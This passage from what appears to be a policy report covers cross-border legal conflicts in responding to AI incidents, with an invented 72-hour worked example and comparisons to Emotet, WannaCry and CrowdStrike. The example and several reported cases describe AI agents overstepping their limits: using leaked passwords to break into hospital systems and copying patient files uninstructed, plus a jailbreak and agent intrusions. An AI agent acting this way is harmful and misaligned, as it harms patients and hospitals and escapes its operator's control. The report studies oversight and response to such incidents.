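**Orders to preserve a machine as evidence.** Switching a computer off erases its working memory, which may hold an AI agent's latest instructions or the passwords it was using. Investigators may therefore order the operator to leave the machine on and untouched, while another government orders it shut down. The operator can often satisfy both by disconnecting the machine from the network, which ends everyone's access to the system but keeps the power on. However, if the agent is still deleting files on the machine, leaving the machine untouched also destroys evidence.

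The operator's next option is to pause the system, copy its memory and then shut it down. Copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, so a stop order that allowed an hour would leave time to copy one server's memory but might not leave enough for hundreds of servers. Memory on specialized AI chips can also be harder to capture than memory on an ordinary computer.

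A continuity order also causes some records to be lost, because a machine that keeps serving patients will overwrite them. If the operator has a spare clean machine, it can move the patients' traffic there and freeze the original. If one government orders the operator to delete a model permanently and another orders it to keep the same files, it is sensible to disable the model first and leave the governments to settle the dispute over the files afterwards.

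### Copies of the weights on foreign soil

A stop order ends the use of a model, but copies of its files may remain on disks in several countries. According to Cyber Security News, the June letter required a license to transfer the models between foreign countries or within one. Reports of the letter do not mention any duty to delete existing copies or return them to the country that issued the letter.

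Under American export rules, storing properly encrypted technology abroad does not count as an export if certain conditions are met, but knowingly giving a foreigner the key counts as releasing the contents. Running a model requires the computer to decrypt the weights, so this exception can apply to stored copies but not to running ones. The operator can usually make a copy abroad unusable by withdrawing the keys and shutting down the machines that have already loaded the weights.

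A host country whose police seized the disks would still need the decryption keys, suitable chips, the operator's software and skilled staff to run the model. It might order the operator's local staff to supply the keys or keep the model running for a hospital. If the operator's home state has forbidden this, the staff face punishment there for obeying and in the host country for refusing.

A government that wants protection from a foreign stop order would need to control a working copy of the system, its keys, and the trained staff to run it. Such a copy would have kept British hospitals connected to Fable in June. But it would also have kept running if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as American officials feared, and the company that could fix it might have been forbidden to send the fix.

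Stop orders have much less effect on models whose developers publish the weights. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could reproduce the exploit demonstration that had alarmed the US government. An order to its developer could have stopped the developer's own service, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

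## A worked example: the first 72 hours of an incident in three jurisdictions

One operator can face all the duties and orders described so far within three days. The incident below is invented, including its hospitals, technical figures and government orders. The laws are real and are described as they stood in early December 2026.

### The invented incident

A California operator sells an agent service built on a model it trained itself. The service runs in data centers in Virginia, Ireland and India, and a Dublin subsidiary manages the Irish site. A small American firm asks an agent to find out what hospitals charge for common operations. The agent finds staff passwords in a leaked file and uses them to enter hospital systems in Ohio, Cork and Chennai. It splits the work across all three data centers, and each logs only its own part.

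The operator keeps the logs apart partly because of the 180-day log rule in CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). One answer in CERT-In's guidance relaxes the rule, but the next, according to the law firm Linklaters, says that foreign service providers' logs must stay in India. A cautious operator therefore leaves them there.

A Dublin hospital that the agent never entered also depends on the operator. The hospital uses the model to check drug doses before nurses give them.

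| Hour | California | Dublin | Mumbai | Reports due | Orders and requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tue 9 a.m. | Tue 5 p.m. | Tue 10:30 p.m. | None | None |
| 2 | Tue 11 a.m. | Tue 7 p.m. | Wed 12:30 a.m. | None | The FBI asks for secrecy |
| 6 | Tue 3 p.m. | Tue 11 p.m. | Wed 4:30 a.m. | India | None |
| 24 | Wed 9 a.m. | Wed 5 p.m. | Wed 10:30 p.m. | None | Indian order to preserve a machine, received at hour 12; US stop order, effective at hour 30 |
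| 48 | Thu 9 a.m. | Thu 5 p.m. | Thu 10:30 p.m. | EU Code of Practice, but only for the gravest disruption | US warrant for the Irish logs |
| 72 | Fri 9 a.m. | Fri 5 p.m. | Fri 10:30 p.m. | Ireland, by hour 74 | The warrant's deadline |

### Hours 0 and 2: finding the agent

At hour 0, monitoring software in Virginia flags a strange login at the Ohio hospital. The operator knows of one agent and one victim. Engineers revoke the agent's access in Virginia within minutes and save a copy of the model version and its settings.

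By hour 2 the engineers find that the parts in Ireland and India kept running, because each site had stored its own copy of the agent's login keys. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with halting dangerous systems, identifies this as a particular difficulty with AI agents, because stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. The engineers suspend the customer's account at every site, which ends the intrusion. One machine in Mumbai still holds the agent's last instructions and passwords in memory.

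The engineers can line up the three sets of logs quickly because the clocks agree. CERT-In lets companies with computers in several countries choose their own time source, provided it does not deviate from India's national ones. The combined logs show the break-ins at Cork and Chennai. They also show that the agent sent 300 patient files from Cork to Virginia, an export of personal data that no employee decided to make. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, gives the example of an agent that must check another subsystem's GDPR compliance before sharing personal data. The paper treats the legal and technical handling of such cases as an open question.

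The operator is lucky to have noticed the intrusion from its own side. Perez recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by about 700 agents without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. With a similar delay, the operator here would not have known it had anything to report until after the first 72 hours.

At hour 3 the operator warns the three hospitals. The hospitals in Ohio and Cork have security staff on call, but the one in Chennai publishes only a general inquiries address, and a clerk forwards the message to its technicians at hour 17. Information Age reported that OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours, about half the period covered here.

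### Hour 6: American secrecy and the Indian report

The operator calls the FBI in the first hour. At hour 2, the FBI asks it to tell nobody outside the United States for 48 hours, because the customer's account may belong to a criminal group that would destroy evidence if warned. But the Indian report is due at hour 6.

CERT-In's list of reportable incidents includes unauthorized access to computer systems, and its directions do not limit the duty to a company's own systems. The directions therefore appear to cover the owner of an intruding agent as well as the victim. The operator could argue that its six-hour reporting period began when it discovered the Chennai break-in at hour 2, but it gains little by waiting until hour 8.

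The FBI has only made a request, which the operator may lawfully decline, so there is no true conflict. A court order to keep only a warrant secret would not create one either. But if a court forbade the operator to reveal the intrusion to anyone, no report could satisfy both countries. The operator would then have to ask the judge for permission to send India a brief report, and would risk prosecution there if the judge refused or answered too late.

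In the example, the least bad lawful action is a short report at hour 5. The operator telephones CERT-In and follows up by email, giving the hospital's name, the times of access and the passwords to change. It leaves out the customer's name and the FBI's interest, and tells the FBI what it has sent. This respects most of the purpose of the request. (The suspended account may have alerted the customer anyway.)

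Some risk remains because the directions also say that companies should provide their logs when they report an incident. The Mumbai log contains the customer's instructions, which American law probably forbids the operator to give to a foreign government. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on what investigators need from such logs, suggests including redacted logs in an incident report and sharing fuller ones if the case merits investigation. So the operator attaches connection records and withholds the instructions. CERT-In can still order it to supply more, even in near real time, and can treat a missed deadline as a violation. An order for the customer's instructions would create a true conflict between Indian and American law unless the customer consented.

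### Hour 24: the stop order and the Dublin hospital

By hour 24, the operator knows that the agent did not change any patient's treatment, so California's 24-hour duty to report an imminent danger to life does not apply. The engineers have blocked the use of leaked passwords, but they can't rule out that another customer's agent will get in another way.

NIS2 would have required an early warning by about hour 26, but Ireland has not yet put the directive into national law. The government had only just obtained approval to publish the necessary bill, according to *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (Irish Legal News, 2026). The operator has to consider Ireland's 2018 regulations, which allow 72 hours. It sends its Irish reports together at a later point.

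The US Commerce Department now sends a letter modeled on the one Anthropic received in June. From hour 30, the operator needs a license to give any foreign person access to the model or to transfer it abroad or within a foreign country. The letter also requires the operator to disable the model on all machines outside the United States. Six hours is tight but feasible, since by Axios's timings users lost access to Fable about four and a half hours after Anthropic received its letter.

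The operator has an older model that the letter does not cover. However, engineers need 10 hours to connect it to the Dublin hospital's records and test it on past prescriptions, so it will be ready at hour 34.

| Action | Obeys the US order? | Keeps dose checks going? | Possible by hour 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the current model running for the hospital | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the model and have pharmacists check doses | Yes | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |
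| Replace it with the older model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep it running under a US license | Yes | Yes | Only if the department answers in time |

The hospital's need is serious, but no Irish authority has ordered the operator to meet it. The operator can therefore obey the only order it has received on the matter, and there is no true conflict. This might change if an Irish court granted the hospital an emergency injunction. If the injunction required only that dose checks continue, pharmacists could do them and the orders would not conflict. If it required the operator to keep an automated service running, the orders would conflict for four hours, until the older model was ready. If it required the operator to keep the current model running, it would conflict with the American letter for as long as both were in force.

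The operator's least bad lawful action is to warn the hospital at once, so that it can bring in extra pharmacists before the model stops at 11 p.m. The older model takes over at 3 a.m. Meanwhile, the operator applies for a license that names this hospital, this use and an end date. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a partial precedent, the department's June decision to let "certain trusted partners" back in. But that decision came two weeks after the first letter, so the operator cannot count on a license by hour 30. It could also ask for four more hours, which is easier for an official to grant.

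Patients bear much of the remaining risk. A tired pharmacist might miss an error that the model would have caught, and the hospital could then blame the operator. The shutdown may also create new reporting duties in Ireland. Under the 2018 regulations (text on Better Regulation), a designated provider of essential services must report a failure at a digital supplier if the failure significantly affects the continuity of the provider's own service. The Government of Ireland's guidance requires an actual interruption of that service, so a hospital that continued to treat patients safely would probably have nothing to report.

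A different reporting threshold applies if the operator's agent service counts as cloud computing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2019), digital providers must report within 72 hours any outage of at least 5 million user-hours, and failing to do so is an offense. If 300,000 people in the EU lose the service at hour 30, the total passes 5 million less than 17 hours later. It is debatable whether a deliberate shutdown is an "incident" under these rules, but the operator has to consider that an American stop order could trigger a duty to report in Ireland.

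### Hour 24: the machine in Mumbai

At hour 12, CERT-In responded to the Indian report by using its power to direct companies during incidents. It ordered the operator to keep the Mumbai machine running, with its memory intact, until examiners arrive at about hour 60. The American letter requires the operator to disable the model on that machine by hour 30. Whether the orders conflict depends on their wording.

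| What the US requires | What India requires | Action that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use the model | Keep the power on | Disconnect the machine from the network |
| Switch the machine off | Keep a copy of its memory | Copy the memory, then switch it off |
| Switch the machine off | Keep it running | None |

The operator interprets "disable" as ending all use, so it disconnects the machine at hour 25 but leaves the power on. Moving the other customers off the machine first takes a few minutes. The operator then tells both governments what it did and asks the Commerce Department to confirm its interpretation. This is the least bad lawful action because it preserves the evidence and the operator can still switch the machine off later. If the department insists on switching it off, the operator should ask CERT-In to accept a copy of the machine's memory, which takes about half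 an hour to make.

When Indian officials arrive to examine the machine, letting them copy all of its memory could amount to transferring the model without an American license, because the memory contains the model weights in readable form. Even the operator's Indian engineers are foreign persons under the letter, so they may not be allowed to examine the memory either, though they can unplug a network cable.

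The agent's instructions and passwords are mostly in the machine's ordinary memory, while most of the weights are in the memory of its AI chips. An American engineer could therefore extract the agent's data for the examiners while they watch, leaving out the customer's own instructions. The examiners might reasonably object that they cannot verify what the engineer left out. If CERT-In demands the entire memory and the department refuses a license, the operator faces a true conflict. It can keep the machine sealed and powered while the governments talk, but it risks punishment in India for withholding evidence, and Indian police could seize the machine.

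Neither order specifies when the model may return to service. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

### Hour 48: an American warrant for the Irish logs

By hour 48, engineers have read most of the logs. They have found no instruction from the customer to break into anything, but they do not yet know why the agent treated the leaked passwords as acceptable to use. The hospitals are working normally, so the EU Code of Practice's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches fits better than its two-day limit for disrupted infrastructure.

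According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, the report must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and the root cause, among other things. The operator can already supply everything except the root cause. It sends an incomplete report now in case the EU's AI Office considers the incident more serious than the operator does.

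The FBI still suspects the customer. At hour 48 a federal judge issues a warrant for all logs of the customer's agent, including those in Ireland, with a deadline of hour 72. The warrant covers the Irish log because the California parent controls its Dublin subsidiary. That log contains the agent's commands, the names of some Cork hospital staff and 2,000 patient files.

The operator's engineers in California have been reading the Irish log since hour 2, under standard contractual clauses that the two companies signed long before. They have viewed it on the Irish computers without copying it to the United States, which was prudent because a copy in Virginia would have made it harder to argue that an American court should respect European law. The operator has already lost part of that argument for the 300 patient files that the agent sent to Virginia, although the GDPR may still apply to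 them.

To apply the test, the operator must consider each part of the log separately. Most of the agent's commands contain no personal data, so the operator can probably produce them without breaking EU law. For the patient files, however, an American warrant alone does not make the transfer lawful under the GDPR, and no other ground clearly fits, since nobody's life depends on the FBI receiving them. If the warrant requires the files by hour 72 and the prosecutor will not change it, there is probably a true conflict.

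The operator has no right to object under the CLOUD Act, because its customer is American and Ireland has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The standard clauses oblige the parent to challenge any government demand it has good reason to think is unlawful. It can still ask the judge to narrow the warrant on comity grounds, but the request does not pause the deadline.

The least bad lawful option is therefore to negotiate before hour 72. The operator immediately offers the prosecutor the Virginia log and the Irish commands, both without patient files. In place of the files, it provides their number and the size and hash of each, and it asks the prosecutor to seek the originals from Ireland by treaty. The offer should appeal to the prosecutor because the FBI wants to know who directed the agent, and the medical histories of patients in Cork will not show that.

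If the prosecutor refuses, the operator has to choose which law to break. It could face daily fines for contempt of court if it withholds the files, or a large GDPR fine if it produces them. Since disclosure can't be undone, the operator has a good reason to withhold the files until a judge has considered the European objection. Even with a successful compromise, the operator might breach the GDPR if the engineers failed to remove a name from the commands.

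### Hour 72: what remains unsettled

The prosecutor accepts the offer an hour before the deadline. The operator then sends two reports to Ireland. The first, under the GDPR, is due at hour 74, because the operator became reasonably certain at hour 2 that the agent had taken patients' data. The hospital in Cork is responsible for its own records and reports separately, but the operator arguably became a controller of the copied files when its agent took them without anyone's instructions. The second report, to Ireland's cybersecurity authority, is a precaution in case the operator counts as a digital provider.

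The operator also corrects its Indian report, which had said that a criminal might have been using the agent. The evidence now suggests that the agent acted without a criminal's direction. Engineers have a fix ready, but the model remains off in Ireland and India while the Commerce Department considers the fix. The Dublin hospital is using the older model. The Indian examiners have taken the agent's part of the memory and sealed the machine.

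Incompatible laws caused only some of these difficulties. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 real incidents of AI harm, and the models found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but did not, they usually lacked the technical capacity rather than the legal authority. Machine classification of public reports is a rough method, but the result fits the first two hours of the example, when the operator had the right to stop its agent but lacked a command that worked at all three sites.

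| Kind of problem | Where it arose | What the operator lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of law | Cork patient files, if the prosecutor had insisted; full memory of the Mumbai machine, if India had insisted | Any action that both governments would accept |
| Delay | US license for the Dublin hospital; treaty request for the patient files | An official answer before the deadline |
| Missing contact | Warning to the Chennai hospital, read 14 hours late | Someone to call at night |
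| Missing technical switch | Agent still running in Ireland and India; four-hour gap in Dublin's automated dose checks | One stop command for all sites; a tested replacement model |

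## How cross-border cybersecurity response handles the same problems

In the worked example, one hospital had nobody to call at night and officials answered after deadlines had passed. Computer security teams have faced both problems for decades. In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted thousands of machines on the internet, and the administrators fighting it had no agreed way to reach one another. The US government funded a permanent response team within weeks. In 1990, a group of such teams formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has members around the world. Their methods spread technical warnings quickly but are less useful when two governments want different things from the same company.

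### Incident teams and the EU's crisis networks

Most countries have a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, which collects reports, works out how an attack operates and warns others who may be vulnerable. India's CERT-In can also order companies to supply logs. Many European teams mainly advise and assist, and leave orders and fines to a regulator. A company may speak more freely to a team that cannot punish it, but such a team cannot compel a reluctant company to share information.

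The Council of the EU's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) sets out who does what when an incident crosses borders within the EU. An incident is "large-scale" if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states. It becomes a "cyber crisis" if it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or poses serious safety risks in several countries.

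| Body | What it may do | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRTs network, for technical experts | Share details of incidents and near misses; help coordinate a response if a member asks | A national team to follow its advice |
| EU-CyCLONe, for national crisis officials | Assess the impact, propose measures and brief ministers | A government or company to carry out those measures |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Run both networks' secretariats, combine national reports and help handle an incident on request | A member state to accept its help |
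| Europol | Help national police respond to suspected criminal attacks, on request | An arrest or search |

The European cyber crisis liaison organisation network (EU-CyCLONe) passes information between technicians and politicians. EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network decide independently whether to activate, so technicians can start without waiting for crisis officials.

The blueprint is non-binding, according to the EU website EU Transition Pathways. It encourages governments to share what they know and leaves each in charge of the response on its own territory. NIS2 goes further and requires authorities to inform other affected member states of a significant incident where appropriate. Neither network can suspend a national order or decide which of two orders a company should obey.

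Parts of the system are unfinished. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common scale of severity, and until it does, two governments can rank the same report differently. The Commission is due to propose a compatible set of secure communication tools by the end of 2026, and the users then have another year to agree on it.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

A company that warns a foreign government usually wants to know who else will see the warning. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a standard that FIRST maintains, answers this with four labels that the sender puts on a message:

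- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER allows sharing within the recipient's organization and with its clients, if they need to know. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's professional community, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* lets the sender add further restrictions and requires recipients to get the sender's explicit permission before sharing more widely. In the worked example, the operator could have marked its hour-5 report to CERT-In as AMBER+STRICT to tell Indian officials how widely they should share it. This would also have given the FBI some reassurance about the suspect.

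The labels depend on trust. The EU blueprint describes the protocol as a kind of informal non-disclosure agreement, and HKCERT, Hong Kong's response team, quotes FIRST's statement that the labels are not meant to affect freedom of information laws in any jurisdiction. A label on OpenAI's emails about the Medicare portal would not have stopped an Australian minister from releasing them in parliament. Marking a file RED also does not make it lawful for an operator to send the file abroad if the GDPR or a blocking statute forbids it.

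### The Emotet takedown

A criminal gang spread the Emotet malware through email attachments and remotely controlled the infected computers as a network, or botnet. It sold access to them to other gangs, which installed ransomware or stole banking details. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries in the operation against the botnet: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* adds Sweden. Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping the network before the takedown on 26 January 2021, according to Wired-Gov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

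Two of the three main servers for the Emotet malware were in the Netherlands, WeLiveSecurity (2021) reported. Dutch police used their own legal powers to enter Emotet's servers, which American agents could not reach alone, according to CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops' hacking in Emotet disruption*. The police replaced the Emotet gang's update with their own file. Infected computers tried to contact the gang's servers about every 15 minutes, and downloaded the police file as if it were a normal update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police ones, so the gang could no longer send commands.

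The file would also reach computers in the United States, where Dutch police had no authority. To address this, FBI agent Newman asked a magistrate judge in North Carolina for the operation's fourth American warrant (*Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, 2021). American rules allow one judge to authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The new warrant would let infected American computers receive the file for 14 days and let investigators collect technical data, such as server lists, but not the contents of communications.

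Newman pointed out that foreign police, not the FBI, had replaced the file. The FBI sought the warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were working as a joint venture. The previous warrant expired on Friday, 19 February, and Newman applied for the new one on Monday, 22 February, so US authorization seems to have lapsed over the weekend. Probably nobody minded the gap in a case against criminals, but a company's lawyers would notice it.

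By 19 February about 2,000 American computers had received the file, out of more than 45,000 that appeared to be infected. A computer could get the file only if it was switched on and contacted the right server. The FBI also told more than 20 American hosting companies that the gang had compromised addresses on their systems, and its staff at embassies alerted authorities in more than 50 countries. National response teams received information about victims so the teams could notify them and help clean their computers.

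Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers worldwide, many presumably in countries that took no part in the operation. The American warrants covered only computers in the United States, and it is unclear what legal authority the police had to use their file to change computers in the nonparticipating countries. An AI operator would be much more likely than a malware gang to challenge that authority in court.

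Emotet returned after almost ten months. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) describes new infections seen on 15 November 2021. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet to help the gang rebuild, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*.

### Operation Endgame and simultaneous action

Police kept investigating Emotet's operators after the takedown. Some of those operators were among the suspects in Operation Endgame, which struck several other malware networks in May 2024, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024). Preparation took more than three years counting from the Emotet takedown, or about two counting from 2022, when Eurojust began to support the case.

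The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024) shows how the countries divided the work. Germany, the Netherlands, France, Denmark, Austria, the United Kingdom and the United States carried out the main operation on 28 and 29 May. Seven more countries, including Ukraine, Switzerland and Armenia, joined through legal assistance. Germany issued eight of the ten international arrest warrants. The 16 searches took place in Armenia, the Netherlands, Portugal and Ukraine, where the authorities had to act under their own law.

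The countries had to act at the same time because a gang that loses its servers in one country can quickly start new ones in another. Eurojust held five coordination meetings, helped prosecutors prepare arrest warrants and requests for evidence, and set up a coordination centre to manage the actions in all the countries at once. Europol organized more than 50 calls. During the operation, more than 20 officers from four countries worked from its command post, and the others used an online version, according to ICTbusiness' *Europol Hits Malware Dropper Ecosystem*.

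This is a scarce resource. Eurojust set up only 16 coordination centres in 2025 for all kinds of crime, Agence Europe reported.

In May 2024, the authorities arrested four people and took down or disrupted more than 100 servers. A year later they had to act against successors of the same malware, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). Bumblebee and Trickbot were among the targets both times, and the second operation took down more than 300 servers. Further actions followed in November 2025 and June 2026. The June action neutralized another 326 servers, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

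Takedowns like these interrupt a criminal business and make it more expensive to run, but they seldom end it while the people behind it are free. An established AI company is unlikely to rebuild a banned service in secret, but someone who has stolen or downloaded a model's weights could. That person would be as hard to stop as Emotet's operators.

### The first day of a fast incident

WannaCry, a ransomware program that copied itself between Windows computers, began to spread on Friday, 12 May 2017. ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) reports early estimates of about 190,000 affected computers in more than 150 countries. ENISA set up a task force, and EU countries used their joint operating procedures for the first time. They exchanged information on the attack through the CSIRTs network.

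However, the Council of the EU's *Cybersecurity* (2017), a note from the Commission to ministers, credits "an individual researcher" with limiting the damage. On the first day the researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program tried to contact before spreading, which he could do without a warrant or any government's permission. Once the address existed, most copies stopped.

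The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks led the EU to adopt an emergency protocol for police. ENISA's *CyLEEx19* describes a 2019 exercise in which investigators from France, the Netherlands, Spain and Norway practiced using it with two banks and a security company. The protocol covers suspected crimes and excludes human error and system failures.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, released an update to its Windows software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to Intelligent CISO's *'Worst over' as worldwide Windows outage winds down* (2024). A defect in the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) lists aviation, emergency services, finance, healthcare and retail among the industries the outage disrupted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed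 machines could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike announced the same day that its own update had caused the outage and that there had been no cyberattack (*To Our Customers and Partners*, 2024). Euronews (2024) reported that ENISA was in contact with member states and would act "if requested to do so". In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, passed on repair advice and analyzed whether attackers might exploit the outage. CISA's *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) calls the response swift but gives no times, so some of these steps may have happened after the first day.

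In both incidents, governments mainly shared information in the first hours, and a private person or company stopped the cause. The information helped, since a hospital that knows how to repair its computers recovers sooner. But neither case tested whether governments could agree on an order, because nobody wanted WannaCry to keep spreading and CrowdStrike withdrew its update voluntarily.

### What an AI incident response could borrow

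Contact lists are the easiest part to copy. ENISA keeps an up-to-date list of EU-CyCLONe's officers and executives and shares it with the network's members, whereas OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to a public inbox for tips. The Budapest Convention's 24/7 network already provides contacts for preserving evidence. An AI list would need a wider range of people, including engineers who can stop a model and officials who can change or lift a stop order, because a cybersecurity team on night duty may have neither the power nor the knowledge to do these things.

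AI incident reports could carry TLP labels without any change to the standard. An operator might send a hospital's security chief the list of stolen passwords marked RED, send other hospitals a description of the agent's traffic marked GREEN, and publish general advice marked CLEAR.

Parallel national orders would help with some conflicts over records. In the worked example, an American warrant demanded files from Ireland. If Irish police had obtained an Irish order for the Dublin subsidiary while the FBI obtained an American one for the Virginia logs, the operator could have obeyed both. The FBI would still have needed legal assistance to receive the Irish files. Eurojust's *Tackling 'Cybercrime as a Service'* stresses that information from one country must also become admissible evidence in another, so investigators need to handle it carefully from the beginning.

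Much of the preparation for the Emotet takedown went into finding hidden servers and people. An AI operator has a known address and usually a legal department, so investigators could prepare parallel orders much faster. They might need only a day or two if prosecutors in the countries involved already knew one another and had agreed on the orders' wording. Surprise would also matter less, unless investigators suspected the operator of destroying evidence.

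Exercises reveal problems that can be hard to spot in a written plan, such as an outdated telephone number or two officials who each expect the other to decide. The EU blueprint calls for a yearly program of exercises that includes companies and NATO, and for ENISA to collect the lessons. The blueprint is due to be tested at the next Cyber Europe, a large exercise that ENISA runs every two years.

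### Where the comparison breaks down

Cyber response networks may not cover some AI incidents. The EU blueprint defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of a digital service. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records clearly meets this definition, but a model that recommends a dangerous dose because it was poorly trained may not, since the service is running and nobody has altered any data. The EU's police protocol would not cover the dosing error either unless someone suspected a crime.

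The CrowdStrike outage is the closest precedent for an incident in which the operator is the source of harm, because the company that caused the outage was also the one best placed to end it. CISA worked closely with CrowdStrike, already its partner in a government-industry group. This arrangement suits an incident whose cause nobody disputes. Airlines could see that their computers had crashed, and CrowdStrike had a strong commercial reason to repair them.

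An AI operator may deny that its model is dangerous, as Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the Fable jailbreak, and may hold the only logs that could show whether it is. Officials cannot freely discuss whether the operator is telling the truth if it joins every call, but if they exclude it, they lose the people who know how to stop the system. They could hold separate calls for repairs and for the investigation, although both might need the same few experts.

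Response teams normally exchange malware samples, the addresses of hostile servers and the hashes of malicious files, and no legitimate owner objects. In an AI incident, the equivalent evidence may include material that belongs to someone, such as customers' conversations, the operator's private instructions to its model or the model's weights. A Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label gives a company little protection if a recipient leaks its most valuable files, and it does not replace an export license.

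Warnings sent on the first day seldom require any of this. Hospitals can block an agent if they know what its traffic looks like. A working jailbreak is harder to handle, because other AI companies need the exact prompts to test their own models, but anyone else who gets them could use them in an attack.

**Models as strategic assets.** Governments protect their AI companies and try to control access to their best models, whereas no government defended Emotet. When the United States restricted Fable in June 2026, it refused an exemption even to Britain, one of its closest security partners. A state may also want to conceal a weakness in a model its own military uses, or one it could exploit in a rival's model. WannaCry offers a precedent, since it spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly exploited for years before telling Microsoft.

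Another difficulty is that the EU's networks do not include the United States or China, where the largest AI operators are based. The blueprint provides for contact with NATO and other partners, but a foreign government can decline to share information.

### The first agreements and exercises on AI

The clearest attempt to apply cyber incident response to AI is a US document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The document is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means it can be shared without restriction.

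The three agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by its operator. The agent that entered the Medicare portal would probably fit, even though it caused no known harm. Under the practices, companies should also coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. The practices are voluntary guidance for companies, so they do not oblige any government to answer a warning or to consult another before issuing an order.

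International work has concentrated on attackers who use AI. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly called on organizations to prepare for threats from frontier AI (Muncaster, 2026, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*). In October, finance ministers of the G7 group of large economies approved tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks against banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). These exercises could still help in an AI incident, since they give officials from several countries practice in making decisions together under time pressure.

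NATO's cyber defense centre in Tallinn used AI agents in its Crossed Swords exercise in November, along with Daybreak, an OpenAI product. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes training in offensive operations, in which the agents were tools for the participants. As described, neither Crossed Swords nor the G7 plan includes a scenario in which an AI operator receives contradictory orders from two governments.

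## Procedures that could be agreed before an incident

Officials who first discuss contradictory orders 24 hours into an incident have no time to write rules. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear accidents, epidemics, air crashes and failing banks, and eventually agreed on some steps in advance in each field. Their experience suggests several procedures for AI incidents. Some would need a treaty or new legislation, others only a memorandum between regulators, and operators can make some preparations without government involvement.

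### The case for ready-made agreements

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, argue that binding global rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They advise governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Each draft would settle the scope, main duties and wording, with modules for different kinds of crisis, and would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Governments could leave the hardest questions, such as how to share the costs, until they bring the agreement into force.

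Their main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. But no emergency prompted the final deal, so the example is weak evidence of how quickly governments can agree after one. The Chernobyl nuclear accident is a better example. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, experts drafted a convention on early notification in about four weeks that summer, and governments adopted it on 26 September. They could work quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

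Even five months is too long for an operator with a six-hour deadline. A draft treaty prepared in advance helps in the first 72 hours only if governments have already signed it or promised to apply it provisionally, which international law allows before a treaty enters into force.

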